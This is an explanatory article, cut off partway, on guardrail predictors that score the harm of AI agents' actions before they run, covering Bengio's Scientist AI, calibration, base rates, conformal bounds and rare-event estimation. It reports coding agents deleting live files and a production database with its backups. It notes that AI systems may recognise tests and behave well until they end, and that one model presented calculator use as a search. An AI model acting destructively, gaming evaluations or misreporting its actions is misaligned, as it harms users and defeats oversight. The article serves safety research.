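# Guardrail predictors: whether they can reliably detect dangerous actions by AI agents

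## What a guardrail predictor does

A guardrail predictor is a model that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that the software around the agent can block risky actions before they happen. An agent is an AI system that can run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, as well as answer questions. Computer scientists have built such checks for simulated robots and arcade games since about 2018. Since 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, has argued for a more ambitious version that could vet the actions of general-purpose AI systems, including systems more capable than people. Whether that can work depends on how accurately a model can predict harm and whether the people who deploy it define "harm" to cover what they care about.

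### From proposal to block

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its file server and asks it to rebuild a test environment. The agent proposes to delete the old test folder and everything in it, tens of thousands of files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) relayed a developer's account of a similar case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the test environment contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, and the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

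With a guardrail in place, the proposal would go to the predictor first. The predictor takes the context (the task, the folder listing, the agent's earlier steps, and whatever the company has recorded about its backups) and the candidate action. It returns one number, P(H | context, action), the probability that H is true given that context and action. H is a yes-or-no variable that is true when the outcome violates the specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes. For the file server, the specification might read "no loss of live files that have no backup". Ordinary code then compares the number with a blocking threshold, C. The action runs if the number is at or below C. Otherwise a fallback replaces the action, and the agent does nothing, the agent revises its plan, or a person decides.

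The number has to come from somewhere, and in Bengio's version it comes from weighing several theories about how things stand. Take some invented figures. One theory is that the test folder holds only copies, in which case deleting it does harm with probability 0.1%, since somebody may have left something valuable there. A rival theory is that the folder holds links to live files and that the deletion tool follows them, in which case the probability of harm is 80%. The evidence so far favors the harmless theory by 90% to 10%. These weights are the posterior, the probability each theory has once the evidence has been taken into account. Averaging over both theories gives

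P(H | context, action) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.081,

or about 8%. If C is 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A predictor that kept only its likeliest theory would have reported 0.1% and let the action through.

Suppose the fallback is a request to search the folder for links, and the search finds none. Suppose also that such a search finds none 99% of the time when there are no links and 2% of the time when there are some. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's old weight by the matching percentage and rescales, so the weight of the theory that the folder contains links falls from 10% to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.891), about 0.2%. The estimated probability of harm falls to roughly 0.3%, and the same deletion now passes. If the search had found links, the estimate would have risen and the agent would have had to propose something else, such as removing the links first.

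The check has to come before the action because an agent can do damage faster than a person reading a log can step in. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, an agent deleted the production database and all the volume-level backups with a single call to the cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed.

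### How it differs from a filter and from a test

Many AI products already have a content filter, which judges whether a piece of text is itself forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Such a filter is little help in the deletion case, because a command to delete a test folder is the same text whether or not the folder contains links to live files. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that without a model of the world one can only check how outputs relate to inputs, while often one wants to check how *outcomes* relate to inputs. The distinction between filters and predictors is not perfectly sharp, though. A language model instructed to work out what a command would lead to is already a crude predictor, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests adapting existing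 language models in roughly this way as a stopgap.

Another safeguard is testing before release, in which developers probe a model for bad behavior, often with teams who try to provoke it, and fix what they find. They learn little when they find nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They grant that testing can support a numerical claim: if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably low in the same conditions. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls tests of this kind "spot checks" and adds that an AI system may recognize a test and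 behave well until it ends.

No developer can try every pair of query and output in advance, so *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging each action as it comes up. The predictor can then work from the actual folder and command, whereas a tester could only have imagined something similar. But the predictor is a trained model too, and unless its developers have some kind of proof, they know how good it is only from testing it on a finite set of actions. Checking at run time removes the need to foresee every situation the agent will meet, but the developers still need to know how the predictor performs in situations that nobody tried.

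### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide any system with a quantitative safety guarantee into three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides assurance that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. On the file server, the world model covers what the deletion tool does with links, where the links lead and whether last night's backup ran. The specification is the sentence about live files. The verifier is the step that compares the estimated risk with C.

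A formula in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows how the first two components combine. Write s for the present situation, a for the action, s′ for a situation that might come next, and τ for one theory. Then, in slightly simplified form,

P(H | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H | s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible next situations. The first factor belongs to the world model: how probable is it, according to this theory, that the action leads to s′? The second belongs to the specification: does s′ count as harm? Nothing in the first factor can make up for a mistake in the second. If whoever wrote the specification forgot customer records, a predictor with a flawless understanding of file systems will give a very low probability of harm to an action that destroys them.

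Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1. Level 2 is a learned distribution over cause-and-effect models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to the models scientists have already proposed. Bengio's approach is roughly at this level. The strongest verifier produces a formal proof, a weaker one produces an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest produces an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing power. A plain guardrail predictor, which compares an estimate with a threshold, is weaker than any of these unless somebody can show how far off the estimate may be.

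One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies seem right. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less reassuring than they suggest, because such a model could exist, perhaps inside the agent, without the guardrail having one as good.

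### Where the proposal came from

Guardrail predictors developed directly from *shields* in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Early shields forbade every action that could lead to an unsafe state. This is often too strict in an environment with any randomness, because there may be no entirely safe course of action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) relaxed this rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They modeled the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each possible next situation after each action. For every available action, they computed the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the program acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks an action if this probability, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, exceeds the probability for the safest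 available action.

With δ at 0.5, for example, the shield allows any action up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 0.2% risk, the limit is 0.4%, and if it carries a 20% risk, the limit is 40%. The shield therefore always allows at least one action, whereas a fixed threshold such as C can block them all. In Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots, shielded programs broke the safety rules less often than unshielded ones, performed better, and needed orders of magnitude fewer rounds of practice.

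The results depend on how accurate the map is, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. They could build a good map for Pac-Man by watching how the opponents move in small mazes, but nobody has a map like that for a company's file server, let alone for the economy. Some recent work on shields addresses the lack of a map. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) still work with known probabilities in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields that learn the map as they go.

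Bengio approached the problem out of concern that AI systems might outstrip human control. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he argued that the usual training methods settle on a single explanation of the data when many would fit equally well, and that the resulting model can be confidently wrong about something that matters for survival. He proposed keeping all the plausible explanations and rejecting an action if any of them predicts major harm. Later that year, the paper with Cohen and others turned this idea into mathematical bounds on the risk. Unlike a shield, these bounds do not require anyone to know the true model beforehand.

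In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues included the idea in their proposal for a Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict, with no goals of its own. Guarding other AI systems is one of its three intended uses. As a guardrail, it would first work out the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimate the probability that the agent's output violates at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability is above a threshold. After a rejection, a simpler AI system that stays within narrower bounds might take over, or a person might make the decision.

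Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero started with more than 15 researchers, according to LawZero (2025), and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put its initial backing at $30 million. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduced the guardrail to one question, whether the agent's intended action will probably hurt someone or something. If it will, the guardrail rejects the action.

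In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that their training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals harm in pursuit of hidden goals. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists problems the argument doesn't cover, including deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. Overlooking a link in a test folder would be an honest mistake, so the theorem doesn't show whether the guardrail would have saved the 48,218 files. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

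### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a guardrail reliable may mean that it is accurate on average, is calibrated, rarely misses a dangerous action, or has a proven bound. A predictor can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them would do harm, a predictor that labels every action safe is 99.9% accurate but misses all 10 harmful actions.

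Average accuracy is the share of decisions a guardrail gets right. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a guardrail that allows every action is 99.9% accurate, even though it stops none of the dangerous ones.

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions it rates at 1% risk turn out harmful. A predictor that assigns 0.1% to all 10,000 actions is perfectly calibrated on this set, and with C at 1% it too blocks nothing. A predictor can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the riskiest actions. If a fifth of the actions rated at 1% are deletions that go wrong 5% of the time, and the rest are file reads that never do, the group averages exactly 1%, but the deletions are five times as dangerous as their rating. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues likewise look beyond average calibration and single out confident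 falsehoods, cases where the predictor is nearly certain but the evidence doesn't justify it.

Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the predictor flags, is the more direct measure for someone who wants to stop harm. If the predictor flags 9 of the 10 dangerous actions, its recall is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. Recall means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the predictor wrongly flags, because a guardrail that blocks everything has 100% recall but is useless. A predictor can have high recall without being calibrated. Suppose it gives 30% to each of the 10 dangerous actions and 0.5% to each of the others. A threshold of 1% then separates them with no misses or false alarms, but the probabilities are badly off, because every action rated at 30% was dangerous.

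A proven bound is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the true probability of harm is no higher than a figure the system can compute. The bounds in the 2024 paper hold only with a certain probability, and they assume realizability, meaning that the true account of the world is among the theories considered and starts with a probability above zero. A correct bound can also be too loose to be of much use. If an action's real risk is 0.01% and the best provable limit is 20%, a guardrail that relies on the limit will block the action at any sensible threshold, along with most of the agent's ordinary work. If nobody has proved a bound for a predictor, even a record of catching every dangerous action over years of use may be a poor guide to how it will handle an action unlike any in that record.

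## How accurate a predictor must be when dangerous actions are rare

An agent that spends most of its time reading files and running tests rarely proposes anything dangerous. Suppose a company's agents propose 10 million actions, of which 100, or one in 100,000, would do harm, and its guardrail has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The guardrail catches 99 of the dangerous actions and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless actions, which makes 99,999 false alarms. Of the 100,098 total alarms, only 99 are real, or about one in a thousand.

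Accuracy again favors the wrong predictor: one that never warns would be right about 99.999% of these actions, and this guardrail about only 99.0%.

Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows where the trouble comes from:

odds of harm after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false alarm rate) = 1/99,999 × (0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 1/1,010.

Raising recall from 0.99 to 1 would barely change the result. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most detectors built with machine learning still had false alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the guardrail in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms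 alongside its 99 real ones.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens when an action is flagged. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, 100,000 alarms take almost 1,700 hours. If the agent just runs a quick search for links before deleting a folder, the company may not notice the extra work. The company could also send each flagged action to a second, slower predictor. If the second predictor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the false alarms fall to about 1,000. A third brings them down to about 10, while the number of dangerous actions caught falls only from 99 to 97. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the errors being independent, and two models trained on similar data will often make the same mistake about the same command.

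After an alarm like the one above, a predictor that reports probabilities should report a 0.1% probability of harm. With C at 1%, as on the file server, a predictor with no better evidence than this would block nothing. To raise the probability of harm from one in 100,000 to 1%, the evidence has to be about a thousand times as common among dangerous actions as among harmless ones.

### Calibration and what the average hides

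Write p̂ for the predictor's estimate. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

P(H | p̂ = p) = p.

Testers rarely have enough actions with exactly the same estimate, so they sort the actions into bins of similar estimates and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share that turned out harmful. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

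ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |p_k − f_k|,

where bin k holds n_k of the N actions, p_k is their average estimate and f_k is the share that did harm. The Brier score is another common measure. It averages the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so it also penalizes a predictor that gives everything the same middling number.

The definition conditions on the estimate and on nothing else. Take a million actions, with invented figures, all of which a predictor rates at 0.01%:

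| Kind of action | Number | Harmful | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 900,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Routine edits | 99,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Deletions in folders with links | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The calibration error is zero, yet the predictor understates the risk of the deletions by a factor of 900, and with C at 1% all of them run. A tester could also require calibration within each kind of action, but would first have to think of "deletions in folders with links" as a kind to check.

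Expected calibration error also changes very little when a predictor makes mistakes near zero, because it adds up absolute gaps between predicted and real risk. Suppose a predictor gives a risk of one in a million to 10 million actions whose real risk is one in a thousand. Most evaluators would call the gap of 0.1 percentage points excellent, but 10,000 harmful actions happen when the estimates imply 10. Mistakes at the top of the scale do much less harm, since the guardrail blocks an action rated at 40% whether its real risk is 40% or 80%, while it lets actions rated near zero run.

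*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss for scoring estimates of very small probabilities. Squared error suits them poorly because if the true probability is one in 10 million, an estimate of zero incurs a penalty of only 10⁻¹⁴. A standard alternative, the Itakura–Saito loss, measures relative error but becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. The proposed loss moves in small steps from the true probability to the estimate. At each value t along the way, it takes the distance between t and the true probability, weights it by 1/(t + ε)^k, and adds it to the total. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. With k above 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low more than one ten times too high.

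The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared language models' forecasts of quantities whose accelerating growth may abruptly stop, such as epidemics and housing prices. The more capable models did worse because they stretched the upper end of their forecasts to follow the growth. When the researchers scored the same forecasts only on whether the outcome would pass a single threshold, the more capable models did better. A forecast can also pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025).

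### How well calibrated current models are

Language models can be well calibrated when they have good reference data. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimate how often an AI agent succeeds at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results, and found calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), all the selected models were better calibrated than the market baseline on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, three quarters of them in sports. Few dangerous actions have such close comparisons or so many past results to draw on, though. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning generally improve calibration, but that newer models are not always better calibrated.

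Models do much worse when they judge their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were properly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Part of the gap between its estimates and results probably comes from selection, because choosing problems that a model rates at 50% or higher favors those it overrates.

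The estimates still ranked problems better than chance, with a solved problem getting a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A guardrail could use such estimates to rank actions, provided someone else worked out what each score means in practice.

These are estimates of success, but an agent that is too sure its command will do what it intends is also too sure that the command is safe, as happened with the linked folders. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the bias. A developer who uses one model as both agent and guardrail could try presenting the agent's proposed actions as the user's.

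Calibration suffers most when conditions change. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested *WildGuard*, a model that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless, on prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. *UniGuard* (2026) varied the interface, the form in which a case reaches the guardrail. Every public guardrail it compared had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one interface that the guardrail wasn't trained on.

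Evidence that is hard to find causes a related problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models questions about financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the same files among many others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 14.8% of the questions wrongly in the first case and 32.5% in the second. All six models became less accurate, and their stated confidence did not fully distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Some of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how the grading program treats partial matches. The setting is still close to a guardrail's, because a predictor on the file server has to find one link among tens of thousands of files.

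Training a guardrail for calibration improves its probability estimates. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from a reply's first few words how likely the finished reply is to be unsafe. Its calibration errors ranged from 0.7 to 9.9 points, compared with 23 to 42 for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because Llama Guard 3 was built to judge finished text. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per dataset and checked each estimate against 16 sampled continuations. The resulting 16,000 continuations per dataset are too few to expect even one event with a probability of one in 100,000.

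Developers can also correct the model's estimates without changing the model, by fitting a curve to past estimates and outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that the traditional corrections made calibration worse on 3,208 forecasting questions from a new source. The paper's new method performed better.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of dangerous actions than real use does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a correction for this, which is exact in theory if dangerous and harmless actions otherwise look the same in both places. It shifts the log-odds, which means multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose half the test actions were dangerous and the predictor gives an action a 99% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 99 to 1. In use, where one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the corrected odds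 are 99 × 1/99,999, which is again about one in a thousand. The guide also cites a result that 50 labeled examples from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. This helps little when harm is rare, because 50 actions drawn from the company's 10 million would almost certainly include no dangerous one.

### How much testing a low miss rate takes

Suppose a guardrail flags every one of n dangerous test cases. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs this probability to be under 5% when m is 0.001:

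0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Establishing 99.9% recall with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 dangerous cases if the predictor misses none, about 4,700 if it misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two. Even the 99% recall in the opening example takes about 300 cases without a miss to establish.

If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, developers would have to review about 300 million real actions to collect 3,000 dangerous ones. They therefore write most of their dangerous test cases or generate them with a model. The calculation then no longer applies directly, because it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the dangerous actions the guardrail will meet. Suppose 2% of the dangerous actions in use are of a kind that the test left out, and the guardrail misses half of those. It then misses at least 1% of all dangerous actions, ten times the 0.1% limit that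 the test seemed to establish.

Published tests of agent guardrails are often far smaller than this. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, reports a false alarm rate of 0% because the default version blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. By the same formula, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 5.8%, or about 580,000 false alarms in 10 million actions. The strictest version blocked 18 of the 50. *NEXUS* (2026) reports that a standard correction cut its risk scorer's calibration error to less than a sixth of its original value, on a test set of about 64 synthetic cases. Even if all 64 had been dangerous and the scorer had caught every one, its miss rate could still have been as high as 4.6%.

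With a small sample, even a modest target can be impossible to meet. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) studies an agent that repairs damaged photographs, where "harm" means making the picture worse. For each candidate threshold, the researchers computed a 95% upper limit on the harm rate among the actions that would pass. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the calculation above to tests with some failures. They had about 220 cases for each of five rounds and wanted the limit to stay below 25%. In one round, no threshold met that target.

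### What conformal risk control guarantees

If a predictor ranks actions sensibly but its probabilities are wrong, a developer can set the threshold by counting. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) turned this idea into a method with a guarantee, and *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps. The developer collects n past actions, records which of them did harm, and chooses a risk budget b. For each possible threshold C, let h(C) be the number of harmful actions that score at or below C and so would have run. The developer then picks the largest C for which

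(h(C) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b.

For example, with 9,999 past actions and a budget of 0.1%, the developer picks the highest C at which no more than 9 harmful actions would have run. By the theorem, the probability that the next action is both harmful and allowed is then at most b. This holds no matter how bad the scores are, but with bad scores the developer must set C so low that the guardrail also blocks most harmless actions.

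The guarantee requires the past actions and the next one to be *exchangeable*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that doesn't change when they are reordered. The proof pools the n past actions with the new one. If every order is equally likely, the new action is equally likely to be any action in the pool, so its chance of being harmful and allowed equals the fraction of the pool that is harmful and allowed. The developer doesn't yet know whether the new action is harmful, so the "+ 1" in the numerator counts it as harmful. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one the developer would pick after seeing the whole pool, and a stricter threshold never lets more harm through.

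The formula limits harmful actions that the guardrail allows as a share of all *proposed* actions. With a budget of 1%, if the guardrail blocks half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions that run could be harmful, although *CORA* describes this budget as ensuring that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The low base rate causes a larger problem. When only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a guardrail that blocks nothing already meets a budget of 1%, and with a reasonable amount of data the method will choose that guardrail. To let through only one dangerous action in the company's 10 million, the budget b has to be one in 10 million. Since the left side of the formula is never less than 1/(n + 1), the developer would need about 10 million labeled actions.

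The developer can instead run the procedure on dangerous actions alone and use it to limit the miss rate. Limiting the miss rate to 0.1% then requires at least 999 dangerous cases. This is about a third of the 3,000 needed earlier because the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of cases the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can yield a threshold with a higher miss rate. For losses of varying size, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method from controlling the average loss to controlling the average loss in the worst cases.

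That extension still requires exchangeability, which fails for several reasons when an agent is in use. The agent's successive actions depend on one another, so *CORA* recommends keeping all the steps of one task together when dividing the data. The actions also change when the company updates the agent or signs up customers with different systems. The guardrail itself can cause a change, because an agent that tries variations until one passes produces actions unlike those in the calibration data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the theory to data that aren't exchangeable. But any extension has to assume some limit on how much new actions differ from past ones, because without a limit all the new actions could be harmful.

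### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Because dangerous cases are scarce, researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them. Most of this work measures how often a language model itself misbehaves, which is the base rate in the odds formula for a guardrail. The same methods could in principle estimate how often a guardrail misses dangerous actions.

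A model's replies vary, so a query that it refuses in every test may still draw a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, p. They use a set of test queries to forecast p for the riskiest query in a much larger set. They give each test query the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

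Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of drawing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, reaching about 1.8 after two more. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then draw a harmful reply about 1.7% of the time.

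Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for an extrapolation this long but coarse for setting a threshold. The test queries and the forecast queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask.

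Later work estimates smaller probabilities through importance sampling, which makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. A reply that the altered model produces a thousand times as often counts for a thousandth as much. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

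Testing a model once on each request can miss harmful replies that appear when the request is repeated. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when they tried each request 10,000 times. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of one request changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

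Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on average 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate needed only 128 samples once the copy was trained. They tested only small models and events whose true probability they could establish separately, so it is unclear how well the method would estimate the chance of a large agent deleting a database.

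Which estimator is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu compared two on very small models and found that the less biased one usually did better when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the other did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate. The population of prompts also matters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the estimated probability depended strongly on which model had written the prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent itself so that the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts its worst failures more accurately.

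The largest test against real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had an unreleased model write a new one, and counted various kinds of misbehavior. After release, it counted the same kinds of misbehavior in real traffic. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so the dangerous actions in the opening example, at one in 100,000, would be only just common enough to measure.

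In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anyone testing a guardrail for the file server this way would need a copy of the server with its links intact.

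## Bounding the risk when the true model of the world is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) bounds the harm from an action by working out, assuming realizability, how high the risk could be according to the theories that remain plausible given the evidence. These bounds do not depend on counting past failures.

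Bengio and colleagues begin with a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which. When an agent proposes an action, each member gives a probability of harm. Averaging the answers works well if most members agree with the one who is right, but if that member alone expects a disaster, the others' low answers pull the average down. Taking the highest answer never understates the risk, because it is at least as high as the right member's answer.

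If a guardrail considers many theories of the world, at least one will predict harm from any given action. But some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail can ignore predictions of harm from the least credible ones. The mathematics determines how credible a theory must be before the guardrail has to consider its prediction.

### One folder, three theories

Suppose the agent on the company's file server again wants to delete the test folder. This time the predictor has three theories, with invented figures:

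| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: the folder holds only copies | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Safe links: it links to live files, and last night's backup worked | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Unsafe links: it links to live files, and the backup failed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average risk is 6.2%, the sum of the last column. With C at 10%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion.

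Bengio and colleagues study two more cautious rules. One, which might be called the weighted-worst rule, multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and returns that theory's unweighted predicted harm. Here it picks "unsafe links" and returns 50%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The other rule reports the highest harm predicted by any theory in a *plausible set*. To build the set, the predictor ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including itself. In the folder example, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With α at 0.2, "unsafe links" is excluded because its posterior of 0.1 is below the required 0.2. The set contains the other two theories, and the reported risk is 2%. With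 α at 0.05, the required posterior falls to 0.05, so "unsafe links" is included and the reported risk is 50%.

The same evidence therefore gives 2%, 6.2% or 50% depending on the rule, and with C at 10%, the choice of rule determines whether the deletion runs. The figure jumps from 2% to 50% when α falls to 0.1.

### When observations are independent

The guarantee for the weighted-worst rule (Proposition 3.3 in the paper) assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process, that the true theory starts with a probability above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. The true theory's posterior then approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, it is always the highest.

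From then on the proof takes one line. Write p* and h* for the true theory's posterior and predicted harm, and p and h for those of the theory that the rule picks:

p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*.

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The right inequality holds because the rule picks the theory with the highest product. Dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*, so the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

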